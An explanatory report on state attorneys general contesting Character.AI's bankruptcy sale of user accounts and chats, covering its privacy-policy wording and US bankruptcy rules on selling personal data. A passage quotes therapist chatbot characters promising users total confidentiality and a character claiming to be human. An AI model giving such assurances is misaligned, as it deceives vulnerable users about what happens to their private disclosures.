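# The attorneys general's claim that Character.AI promised never to sell its users' data

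## What is Character.AI selling, and who is objecting?

Character.AI is an online service where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Former Google researchers founded Character Technologies, the company behind the service, in 2021. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and now wants to sell the service together with its users' accounts and saved chats. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia (together, "the states") have asked the bankruptcy court to refuse the proposed terms. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and enforces its consumer-protection law. The states argue, among other things, that Character.AI had promised its users not to sell their data.

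Character.AI's customer data includes conversations that ran for weeks or months, whereas a bankrupt retailer's typically consists of names, addresses and purchases. The company stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In the Illinois Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the states say that users told characters posing as therapists and physicians about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that some characters drew children and adults into sexually explicit talk. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, possibly to other location data, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user, so a buyer would have a good idea of who wrote it.

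The states say the sale includes more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first figure comes from the company's own records, which Kentucky cited in a complaint as showing more than 21.6 million US accounts. The coalition repeated the figure in its first court filing, the subject of Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The second covers accounts whose holders declared an age under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). It leaves out children who entered an adult's birth date, so the real number of minors' accounts is probably higher.

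### The bankruptcy and the first objections

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, where Judge Brendan Shannon has the case (number 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep running under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Lawyers call the company the debtor and the filing date the petition date.

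Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The litigation includes lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. The company had settled several such suits earlier in the year, but the legal trouble still deterred buyers. Before the filing, it approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. Its banker blamed the litigation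 and the regulators.

So the company set out to sell "all or substantially all of its assets" under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which it posted for users on 5 November. A section 363 sale is outside the bankrupt company's ordinary business and needs the court's approval. Buyers like these sales because they can take the assets "free and clear" of the seller's old debts and claims against the seller. If the judge approves the sale, he signs a sale order that sets the terms, which could include a requirement that the buyer honour users' deletion requests.

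Auctions of this kind often open with a stalking horse, a first bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum price. Preparing that offer costs money, and another bidder may top it, so the stalking horse usually negotiates a break-up fee, which it collects if it loses. Character.AI had two stalking horses because it was selling two different things.

Disney was the first buyer, with an agreement dated 13 October. For $20 million, its affiliate Disney Worldwide Services would get a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, plus certain legal claims belonging to the company. Disney could use the licensed property for ever, but the owner could also use it and license it to others. The deal does not include users' data. It explicitly leaves out the consumer app and the chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing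 business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) describes the licence as covering training and safety code but not the finished models.

On 14 October, two days after the petition, 40 attorneys general filed a notice of interest and reservation of rights. Such a notice does not block a sale. Bot Mutiny reported that they used it to warn everyone involved of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address, and to keep their right to object later. By the time of the platform objection in November, the coalition had grown to 42.

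On 27 October the U.S. Trustee also objected. The U.S. Trustee is the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, and does not take charge of the company or its property. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that the objection asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. The court later ordered the appointment of one.

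On 4 November, Judge Shannon approved the bidding procedures, the rules for the auction, over the objections of 40 attorneys general to Disney's terms. Disney kept a break-up fee of $700,000, and a rival for its part of the assets would have to offer at least $21.7 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. A clause that would have treated silence as consent was removed. The new deadline for bids was 24 November, with the auction on 1 December. On 11 November, the states filed a separate objection to the Disney licence itself, but their complaint about selling users' data is really about the other sale.

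Users had little part in this. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company argued its users, 163 million by its count (the 21 million figure covers only US accounts), are not creditors. It proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. In practice, that left public officials to argue for them.

### The platform bid and its unnamed backer

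On Saturday 14 November the company named its second stalking horse, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. The schedule of assets covers nearly everything Disney had left. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the website and apps, all the AI models with their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), the brand, nine patents, advertising and analytics data, and users' account information and chat content. The assets also include records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks. The bidder would also take over 55 contracts. If it lost the auction, it would receive $350,000, or 3.5 per cent of its offer.

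The company did not disclose who was behind the offer from Smirks and Pangs, which was formed in Delaware on 13 November, the day before its selection. The notice to the court named no owner, and on 19 November the company asked Judge Shannon for permission to keep the bidder's financial sponsor confidential. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company argued disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and weaken it against competitors in AI. This was a strange trade secret to claim, since it was the identity of the people who would hold millions of strangers' private conversations.

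The states objected to the platform sale at about the same time. The Illinois Attorney General's press release gives the date as Monday 23 November, but the court copy it links to has 21 November in its file name. The file names of other documents in the case give the filing date or the day after, so 20 or 21 November looks more likely.

Much of the states' objection concerns the bidder, Smirks and Pangs. They complained that the sale contract named no parent company or investors, and allowed for foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. They also pointed out that the contract required the bidder to hire one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, even though the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it. The hiring requirement may well be consistent with that statement, because the company's notice made an exception for connections arising from the sale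 agreement itself. A more serious complaint was that bidders had received information about Character.AI's safety failures and legal exposure that the company had not shared with the court, the states or its users.

The states also say that Character.AI told consumers it would not sell their personal information, and that the contract would not bind the buyer to the company's privacy policies. They add that the chatbot service itself appears to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They asked the judge to reject the sale terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and deny it the $350,000. They argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions that protect users.

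They got half of what they wanted on the lead bidder. In the week of 23 November, Judge Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Faisal writes that Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages, wholly owns Smirks and Pangs. After the disclosure, the U.S. Trustee and the privacy ombudsman withdrew only their objections to the choice of bidder, Giella writes, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The states remained opposed, which makes sense because knowing who owns the bidder doesn't limit what the owner may do with the chats.

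### The auction result and the hearing

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on 1 December. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the winning bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International reported that the cash part is $24.7 million. That is almost two and a half times the winner's opening offer. Immersive Holdings LLC, the backup bidder, pushed the price up by bidding $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million.

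The price matters to the data dispute because creditors are waiting for the money. Even if all of Disney's $20 million counts as new cash, the two deals together bring in $44.7 million, less than the company owed when it filed. The new cash may well be less than that, because Disney had already paid the company $7.5 million by mid-October. The winning bid is for a working service with its existing users. If the court excluded the accounts and chats from the sale, it could expect the bidder to want a discount or withdraw. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the $24.7 million is for the conversations.

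In the same announcement, the company told its critics that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that the information would move with it so that existing users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It added that the transfer would exclude the accounts of under-18 users and their data. The first point has some merit, because taking over a chatbot service and keeping it open is a different business from buying files to resell them, and a user partway through a months-long story would presumably be annoyed to lose it. But the chats are among the things the buyer is paying for. Whether that counts as selling users' data depends on what the company had promised.

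As of 6 December 2026, Judge Shannon had not ruled on either deal. The hearing, first set for 3 and 4 December, is now due on 7 and 8 December. He must decide whether the platform may be sold, whether the sale may include users' accounts and chats, and what duties, if any, the sale order will put on the buyer. Two of the states' requests are now largely moot because the backer has been named and Smirks and Pangs will collect no break-up fee if its own purchase closes. Under the November notice, parties may still contest how the auction ran and any changes to a stalking horse's contract, but they can no longer raise a new objection to the winner's identity if the winner was already a stalking horse. The states' existing objection to the sale terms is still before the court. If the judge approves both deals, the company expects to close them on or about 31 December. If the Smirks and Pangs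 purchase falls through, Immersive Holdings has the right to buy the platform instead.

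## What did Character.AI tell users about selling their data?

All 42 attorneys general joined the same objection, but several of their offices also issued their own press releases, which describe Character.AI's promise in different words. The word "never" comes from William Tong of Connecticut, who said on 24 November, "Character.AI promised users they would never sell their personal information" (Greenwich Free Press, *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private*). Two days later, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the phrase to the attorneys general as a group, which makes it sound like wording the coalition agreed on.

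Other offices were more careful. The Illinois Attorney General wrote only that the company had told consumers "that their personal information would not be sold". North Carolina's claim was weaker still. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), Attorney General Jeff Jackson's office said on 30 November that the company was trying to auction the data without honouring the promises it made when collecting it. This is easier to defend than a claim about selling, because it could cover other promises, such as a promise to delete data on request.

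Some attorneys general argued on other grounds. Constantin quotes California's Rob Bonta as saying, "This kind of behavior is illegal under federal and California law." His office's release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), opens with the lack of safeguards for users. Giella quotes Maryland's Anthony Brown making the same complaint.

Judge Shannon will rule on the states' objection, not the press releases. The states filed it on 20 November, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). In summarising its arguments, the Connecticut and Illinois offices cite only one piece of the company's own writing, a sentence from the privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They cite it alongside federal children's-privacy law to argue that bankruptcy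 doesn't free a company from the laws that protect this data. The public case for a written promise therefore rests on that one sentence, which Tong paraphrases loosely.

### The sentence about selling

"Monetary consideration" is a legal term for payment in money, and it probably comes from American state privacy law. California's consumer privacy act, for example, counts it as a sale when a business gives personal information to a third party for "monetary or other valuable consideration". Under that definition, a company can sell data without being paid money, for instance by letting an advertising network collect information about its users in return for better-targeted ads. Companies that do this often write that they don't sell data for money, then let users opt out of the other kinds of sale.

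Character.AI's policy seems to follow that pattern. In July, the legal-information site Terms.Law (2026) published an automated review of the policy that lists advertising and analytics providers among the recipients of users' data. The review also lists a right to opt out of "sales or targeted advertising", "depending on where you live". A company that made no sales of any kind would have little reason to offer an opt-out from them, although some companies include one as a precaution. Whoever drafted the no-sale sentence was most likely thinking about advertising and data brokers, not about what would happen if the company failed.

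The words "for monetary consideration" leave room for unpaid exchanges with advertisers, but Smirks and Pangs is paying millions of dollars in cash. If handing over the accounts and chats along with the rest of the business counts as selling personal information, the sentence covers it. Whether it counts is a legal question that depends partly on the rest of the policy.

The tense is a bigger problem for Tong's version. "We do not sell" describes what a company does now, whereas "would never sell" also covers anything it might do later. An ordinary user could fairly read the first as a commitment, because people consult a privacy policy to learn what will happen to their data. But a privacy policy can change, and Character.AI issued two new versions of this one in the 14 months before its bankruptcy. By promising never to sell, Character.AI would have told users that this part of the policy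 was permanent.

Neither Connecticut nor Illinois says which section of the policy contains the sentence or quotes the text around it. That matters because a drafter who wanted to exempt a sale of the whole business might well do so in the next line. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes a main policy for everyone and a separate document called "Regional Privacy Disclosures", with supplementary terms for residents of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Given where the phrase comes from, the sentence could plausibly be in the American part of the regional document. It would then apply only to US residents, which would matter little to the states but a good deal to users elsewhere.

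### The clause about selling the business

Under the heading "Business Transfers", the policy also states that the company "may disclose certain information" while negotiating or completing a merger, a financing, a sale of company assets, or another company's purchase of all or part of the business. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the U.S. Trustee quoted this clause in the objection of 27 October. The clause is in the main policy, which covers users everywhere. Terms.Law points to Section 3, which lists the people and companies that may receive data, including a buyer or successor.

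The Trustee called the wording "ambiguous" because the company wrote that it may "disclose" personal information, not that it may transfer or sell it. This objection has some merit. Companies for sale routinely show bidders confidential records to help them decide what to offer, and the bidders are then supposed to return or destroy the records. A clause about disclosing information "during negotiations" describes that situation quite well. Letting the winning bidder keep every account and conversation goes much further. But the clause also covers the closing of a deal, when the buyer takes possession and no longer needs to inspect anything.

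"Certain information" is vague too. It could mean the number of subscribers or 21 million people's chat histories, and a user who read the clause in 2025 could not have told which. The clause, as the Trustee quotes it, also doesn't mention bankruptcy. But "sale of company assets" fairly describes what the company is now doing, and most readers would probably accept that the phrase covers a sale in bankruptcy.

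Outside readers have tended to read the policy broadly. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, writes that it permits the transfer of personal information if the company is sold, which goes further than the quoted words. She also quotes Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Saubestre reads the clause as reserving a right to disclose user data in a sale, whatever users expect to happen to their most private conversations. She thinks this is bad for users and that customers should have to opt in before their data is transferred in a sale. Her reading carries some weight because she would presumably have preferred a narrower one.

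In its reply to the Trustee, Character.AI argued that the policy in force when it filed for bankruptcy permits the sale and transfer of user data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*.

### Which version applied, and what changed

Two versions of the policy matter here, one dated 27 August 2025 and the other 1 July 2026. The July version was in force on 12 October, the date of the bankruptcy petition. The page still had the July date when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October.

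The Trustee was suspicious of the July update's timing, writing that the company revised its policy while it "was apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". An obvious worry is that Character.AI had no business-transfer clause until it needed one, and quietly added it a few months before putting its users' chats up for auction.

The "Business Transfers" clause was in place before the July update. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, captured the August 2025 version on 13 June 2026. The anoni.net community obtained that copy for *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* and found that the clause already contained the phrase the company now relies on, "may disclose certain information". The clause covered mergers, acquisitions and sales of company assets. Character.AI had therefore told users about possible disclosure in a sale more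 than a year before it went bankrupt, though it may have changed other words in the clause in July.

It is unclear how the July update affected the rest of the policy. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded one added sentence, three removed sentences and six modified ones, out of 308, but the tracker had mostly picked up text from the website's interface, including messages about ad breaks and about "Lorebooks", a feature for linking characters. It rated the change as minor but said it couldn't determine what had happened to the privacy terms themselves. On 2 July it logged changes to two more sentences. It also withdrew ten clauses it had published from this policy because their quoted text appeared in none of its captures.

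This uncertainty affects the policy sentence that best supports the states' claim. Their offices wrote that the policy "told users" that the company doesn't sell personal information for money, but they didn't name the version. The sentence may have been in both versions. If the company dropped it in July, however, the states would be quoting a policy that was no longer in force on the petition date, which has special importance in bankruptcy law. Nothing suggests that the company dropped the sentence, and the past tense is natural in a press release, but the published comparisons don't rule out a removal. The company or the states could settle the matter by comparing the two versions.

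Versions of the policy from before August 2025 also matter, because the service had already been collecting conversations for years. Someone who signed up in 2023 and left in 2024 never saw either of the two later policies. The Trustee asked the company to "make a record" of the earlier versions for the court, showing whether they disclosed that personal information might be transferred to a buyer in a sale or reorganisation. The Trustee also wanted to know how the company had told users about changes and whether it gave them enough notice.

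According to TechIssuesToday, Character.AI messaged users before its new terms of service took effect on 27 August 2025, and some posted screenshots and asked whether the company was about to sell their data. This was about a year before the current dispute. These reactions suggest that at least some people noticed the new terms, but we can infer little from them about the millions who presumably accepted the terms without reading them.

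Character.AI may be able to answer part of the Trustee's question quickly. Jones reports that, according to the states, the company told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it. If those records are as good as the company suggested, it should know which promises it had made about at least the training data.

### What the characters promised

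The chatbots gave the most emphatic assurances. Testers from two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, asked a character posing as a therapist whether it would share what they told it. The character replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The states reported the exchange in their notice of 14 October, and the Trustee repeated it to the court two weeks later.

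Smalley quotes another reply from the Trustee's filing, in which the chatbot answered, "Not without your explicit permission," and described itself as "a safe, confidential space". It added that it wouldn't share anything from the conversation unless the user agreed.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint June 10* (2025) includes a similar reply from an earlier test. The user asked a Character.AI "therapist" for an assurance of confidentiality before sharing private information. The chatbot called privacy a core part of therapy and replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential." It made one exception, for a subpoena or other legal demand. A human therapist might tell a new patient roughly the same thing, which makes the reply more persuasive than a blanket promise. The federation objected that the company could use what people typed for other purposes,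 including marketing and training its models.

These assurances are much broader than the no-sale sentence. A promise to keep a conversation "between you and me" rules out giving it to anyone, with or without payment, and has no exception for a merger or bankruptcy. The states would have a far easier case if the company's management had put that promise in the privacy policy.

But these replies came from a language model playing a part, not from the company's management, and keeping secrets is part of playing a convincing therapist. The same system will make other claims that fit a role. Andelka Phillips, a technology-law scholar at the University of Leicester, reports in *The Ticker Tape* that when she asked a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde in November 2026 whether it was human, it replied, "I am quite human, I assure you." She had a similar exchange with a time traveller. Nobody would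 treat Wilde's answer as Character.AI's official position on whether its chatbots are people, so it's hard to see why the therapist's answer should be its official position on data sales.

The tests also can't show how common such replies were, because the testers chose the characters and the questions, and the published accounts quote only a handful of answers. Other characters might have answered quite differently.

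None of this excuses the company, which built the service, ran it for profit and kept hosting therapist characters after the federation complained about them in June 2025. Rijo reports that in their October notice, the states told the court that any buyer should have to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. Someone in distress who asks a direct question about privacy and gets a direct answer is unlikely to check it against Section 3 of a legal document. Although the replies are poor evidence of what the privacy policy provides, they strongly suggest that some users had reason to believe their chats were private, and they may count as deception under consumer-protection law.

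According to Terms.Law, Character.AI's policy lists chat messages among the data the company collects and may use to train its models, and asks users not to include sensitive personal information. A user who followed that request could not discuss most of what people tell a therapist.

### What the company said after the filing

When Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October, it also assured users that their data "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy", a line quoted in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. This gave users only what the policy already gave them, and the policy includes the business-transfer clause. A worried user might still have taken it to mean that the chats would stay where they were. On 27 October, about two weeks after the bankruptcy filing, the company told the court that the policy permits the sale. The two statements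 are consistent, but only someone who had read the clause would have expected the second.

In the same court reply, the company wrote that it doesn't share chat content for advertising. This statement doesn't cover the company's own use of chats or their transfer to a buyer.

These later statements also matter little as promises, because by October 2026 people had already typed the conversations that the company is now selling. When they decided what to say, they could have relied on the policy or on a chatbot's answer, but not on a bankruptcy announcement.

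Character.AI told users in writing that it doesn't sell personal information for money, but that it might disclose some of their information if it sold its business. The policy text that the states' offices, the Trustee and the press have quoted contains no promise never to sell users' data or to keep chats out of a sale of the company, and the promise that conversations would stay private came from the chatbot characters.

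## When does a privacy promise limit a bankruptcy sale?

A company that promised not to share its customers' data can still sell it in bankruptcy if a judge approves. This rule is in section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code). Congress wrote it after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer details it had said it would never share. According to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, the resulting 2005 law defined personally identifiable information (PII), limited its sale, and created the consumer privacy ombudsman.

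Senator Patrick Leahy, who sponsored the rule with Orrin Hatch, told the Senate that once a company says it will keep "your kids' information confidential, it will be". Bradley (2023), a law professor at the University of Kentucky, thinks Leahy oversold the rule, and the statute's wording supports Bradley. For *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, he studied 141 bankruptcies from 2005 to mid-2020 in which an ombudsman filed a written report on a sale of consumer data.

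### How the restriction works

The starting point is permissive. A bankrupt company may use a section 363 sale for any of its property, including a customer database. (The statute gives this power to "the trustee", but in most Chapter 11 cases the company itself fills that role. The U.S. Trustee is someone else.)

The privacy restriction applies only if the company, while offering a product or service, told people about "a policy prohibiting the transfer of personally identifiable information" to anyone other than its affiliates (roughly, companies that share its ownership). The policy must also have been in effect on the date of the bankruptcy petition. If either condition fails, the ordinary rule for selling property applies.

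If both conditions hold, the company may not sell the PII to anyone unless one of two exceptions applies. Paragraph (A) allows a sale that is consistent with the policy. For example, if the policy bans transfers without the customer's consent, the company may sell the records of customers who have consented.

Paragraph (B) applies to sales that break the promise. The U.S. Trustee must first appoint an ombudsman, and the court must hold a hearing. The judge must then give "due consideration to the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale and find "that no showing was made" that the sale would violate nonbankruptcy law (any law outside the Bankruptcy Code).

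Breaking a privacy promise doesn't by itself bar a sale. If it did, paragraph (B) would have almost no purpose, because a sale that keeps the promise can already proceed under paragraph (A). A judge may still refuse such a sale because of its circumstances, and must refuse it if someone shows that it would break another law. The broken promise may help to show this, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers.

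The wording "no showing was made" favours the seller, because the company doesn't have to prove that the sale is lawful. As Bradley reads the text, the burden seems to fall on whoever says the sale is unlawful, and one ombudsman apparently thought the judge needed to consider the question only if somebody raised it. That is a serious weakness in a small case where nobody speaks for the customers. It matters less when 42 attorneys general have objected, although they would still have to show that the sale is unlawful.

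### Why the petition date matters

The statute refers to the policy in effect when the bankruptcy began, which may differ from the one customers saw when they handed over their data. Read literally, it lets a company replace a strict policy with a loose one, file for bankruptcy the next day and avoid the restriction. Bradley calls this "an invitation for mischief". He adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has treated some retroactive policy changes as unfair or deceptive.

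Some ombudsmen read "in effect" more generously, arguing that an old policy remains in effect for data collected under it, at least until the company has properly replaced it. The ombudsman in the 2009 General Motors bankruptcy took this approach to a transfer clause that the company had added only the month before. He wrote that the case might not have needed an ombudsman if the clause had been several years old. This reading fits general privacy law better, but Bradley thinks it is a minority view.

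The petition-date rule also makes the word "never" less important. A policy in force on the day of filing triggers the restriction whether it says "we do not transfer your data" or "we will never transfer your data". Under the literal reading, a promise never to transfer data doesn't count if the company removed that promise from its policy a month before filing.

### Are chats personally identifiable information?

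The restriction protects only personally identifiable information (PII). Section 101(41A) in the U.S. Code (2017) defines PII in two parts. The first is a fixed list: a person's name, home address, email or other electronic address, home telephone number, social security number and credit card number. These details count only if the person gave them to the company to obtain something for personal, family or household use.

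The second part covers information that the company holds in connection with an item on that list. This includes birth dates, birthplaces and any other information about an identified person that, "if disclosed, will result in contacting or identifying such individual physically or electronically".

Character.AI's user accounts clearly contain some PII. According to Bot Mutiny, the U.S. Trustee's objection lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and payment information among the data the company holds. It also lists locations, interests, photos, biographies and chats, which are harder to classify.

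A saved chat meets part of the definition if the company sells it with the user's name or email address attached. But disclosing the chat must also "result in" someone identifying or contacting the user. That could happen with a message that names the user's school and street, but probably not with one about fighting a dragon. A court that applied the definition strictly would have to sort millions of conversations line by line. A judge would more likely treat an account and its chats as one record, which identifies the user because it includes the email address.

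That argument gets weaker if the company removes the names and email addresses and sells only the chats. The text would then no longer be connected to anything on the list, even if a reader could work out who wrote it. Sydney Saubestre, the privacy analyst Smalley interviewed, warned that months of detailed chats can identify people even without their names. Congress was thinking of customer lists in 2005, and those reveal much less than chats do once the names are removed.

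Bradley puts IP addresses, usernames, locations and browsing data outside the definition when nothing on the list accompanies them. A lawyer could argue that an IP address stored beside a name or email address belongs in the second part of the definition because it helps to identify the user. The argument that an IP address is "an electronic address" is weaker, because the list covers only what a person provided, and a user's device sends its IP address automatically.

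Risk scores fit the definition least well. Users didn't provide them, since the company produced them, and a high score alone doesn't reveal whose it is. A score could still be among the most damaging information in the file, but the definition depends on whether information identifies a person, not on how much harm its exposure would do.

It also appears to leave out the people users talked about. A teenager may have told a chatbot about a friend's eating disorder, but the friend gave Character.AI no information and may never have heard of it.

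The statute still covers the platform sale despite these gaps, because the buyer wants working accounts with their login details. But the gaps could affect the conditions a judge attaches, since protections limited to PII might leave out much of what users care about. The U.S. Trustee seems to have anticipated this when it asked in its objection for an ombudsman to consider PII, "other sensitive personal information, and personal information about minors".

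### What the ombudsman does

Under section 332 of the U.S. Code, *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), when a sale needs a hearing under paragraph (B), the court must order the U.S. Trustee to appoint one disinterested person (someone with no stake in the outcome) as ombudsman. The U.S. Trustee can't take the post. The appointment must come at least seven days before the hearing, a deadline that was five days until Congress changed it in 2009.

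The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the judge information about the proposed sale. The section lists four matters that this information may include:

- the company's privacy policy;
- the privacy that consumers might lose or gain if the court approves the sale;
- the other costs or benefits to consumers;
- alternatives that would reduce the loss of privacy or the costs.

One ombudsman argued that customers' information might be safer with a solvent buyer, because a bankrupt company may have lost the staff who kept its systems secure. Bradley replies that destroying the data would protect customers even better, and that ombudsmen rarely suggest it.

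Ombudsmen also consider the money that creditors would lose if the court blocked a sale. That loss isn't one of the four matters, but the list isn't exclusive. Bradley found six reports that openly weighed consumers' privacy against the data's value to the bankrupt company, and another 21 that referred to "practical considerations" or something similar.

Seven days is little time to investigate a company's data practices. In Bradley's sample, the median time between an ombudsman's appointment and first written report was 15 days, but in 28 of the 141 cases the gap was under a week. When the outdoor-goods retailer Gander Mountain went bankrupt, its ombudsman learned the auction results on a Friday and had four days, including the weekend, to finish her report. Character.AI's ombudsman had more warning. The auction ended only six days before the scheduled hearing, but the ombudsman had already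 examined the winning bidder.

*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, says judges tend to defer to ombudsmen's recommendations, though they don't have to. The ombudsmen's fees come out of the bankrupt company's assets. The median fee in Bradley's sample was just under $14,000, but a complicated case can cost far more.

A judge may also appoint an ombudsman when the statute doesn't require one. Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that went bankrupt in 2022, argued that it could sell the data of about 600,000 customers without breaking its privacy policy. The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman anyway because he thought a neutral adviser would help. The ombudsman's report was 86 pages long, and *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* puts her fees at about $127,000 by the end of June 2023.

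As the Celsius appointment suggests, the appointment of an ombudsman in Delaware doesn't by itself show that Judge Shannon thinks the policy prohibits the sale. Character.AI told the court that it didn't need an ombudsman but would consent to one "under appropriate circumstances", according to Bot Mutiny.

### Three invented policies

Three hypothetical bankrupt companies are each selling their whole business, including customers' names, email addresses and messages, to an unrelated buyer. Each company's privacy policy was in force on the date of its bankruptcy petition.

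The first company's policy says, "We will never share your data." Handing the database to a buyer is sharing it, so the policy prohibits the transfer and the restriction applies. Because the sale isn't consistent with the policy, the company can't use paragraph (A) and needs an ombudsman, a hearing and the judge's approval under paragraph (B). Customers who read "never" as a guarantee can't veto the sale, and the judge may approve it, probably with conditions, if nobody shows that it would break another law.

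Slightly different wording might have let this company sell its customers' data without breaking its promise. Many policies promise not to share data with "third parties", and one ombudsman suggested that a buyer of the whole company takes its place and so arguably isn't a third party. He thought "outside parties" was stricter. Few customers are likely to have noticed the difference.

The second company's policy says, "We do not sell your data," and doesn't mention what happens if the business changes hands. The restriction covers policies that prohibit a "transfer", and a company can transfer data in many ways without selling it. The customers have the better argument for applying the restriction here, because this transfer is a sale for money and the policy makes no exception for it. A cautious judge would use paragraph (B). The buyer's lawyers could argue that the policy bans only trading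 in customer data, not selling the company itself. If the judge agreed, the restriction wouldn't apply. The court could approve the sale in either case.

The third company's policy contains the same sentence, followed by another: "If we sell our business, we may transfer your data to the buyer." A judge could decide that this policy doesn't prohibit the transfer, so the restriction doesn't apply. Or the judge could decide that the policy prohibits other sales but is consistent with this one, which satisfies paragraph (A). Either way, section 363(b)(1) doesn't require an ombudsman or the special finding about nonbankruptcy law. Those other laws still apply, but opponents of the sale can't use paragraph (B) to raise them.

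Companies routinely argue that their privacy policies allow them to share data with an acquirer. In 2020, the US business behind the café chain Le Pain Quotidien told a Delaware bankruptcy court that it needed no ombudsman because its policy allowed it to share information with a company that acquired it. In Bradley's docket searches, this argument always succeeded. Character.AI makes the same argument about its disputed clause.

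### Criticism and defence

The obvious objection to section 363(b)(1) is that the seller's own privacy policy determines which safeguards apply. A company that promised its customers a great deal of privacy faces a hearing and an ombudsman, while one that reserved the right to transfer everything may face neither, even though its customers may have shared equally private information. Saubestre told Smalley that people accept a privacy policy long before anyone is thinking about a sale, and that this agreement shouldn't be their only protection.

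Companies have adapted to the incentive. Bradley cites a 2015 *New York Times* survey in which 85 of 99 websites said they might transfer users' information in a merger, bankruptcy or similar deal. He also found 80 bankruptcy cases whose filings contained stock language saying that no ombudsman was necessary. The records often don't show whether those companies had any protected data to sell, so it's unclear how many customer lists escaped review. Lawyers had put similar language in a motion to sell oil and gas properties.

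The restriction covers sales under section 363, but it also leaves out sales that a company makes through a reorganisation plan, which sets out how it will pay its creditors and leave bankruptcy. Bradley found no case in which an ombudsman reviewed such a sale. His 141 cases average fewer than ten a year, in a period when debtors filed thousands of Chapter 11 cases annually.

Critics also question how much ombudsmen achieve once appointed. In nearly every report in the sample, the ombudsman suggested changes and then let the sale proceed. The ombudsmen reused long passages from earlier reports, occasionally including the typing errors. Most recommended conditions from the Toysmart settlement, such as requiring the buyer to be in the same line of business and to follow the old privacy policy. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) says those conditions are still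 the template for sales that violate a privacy policy.

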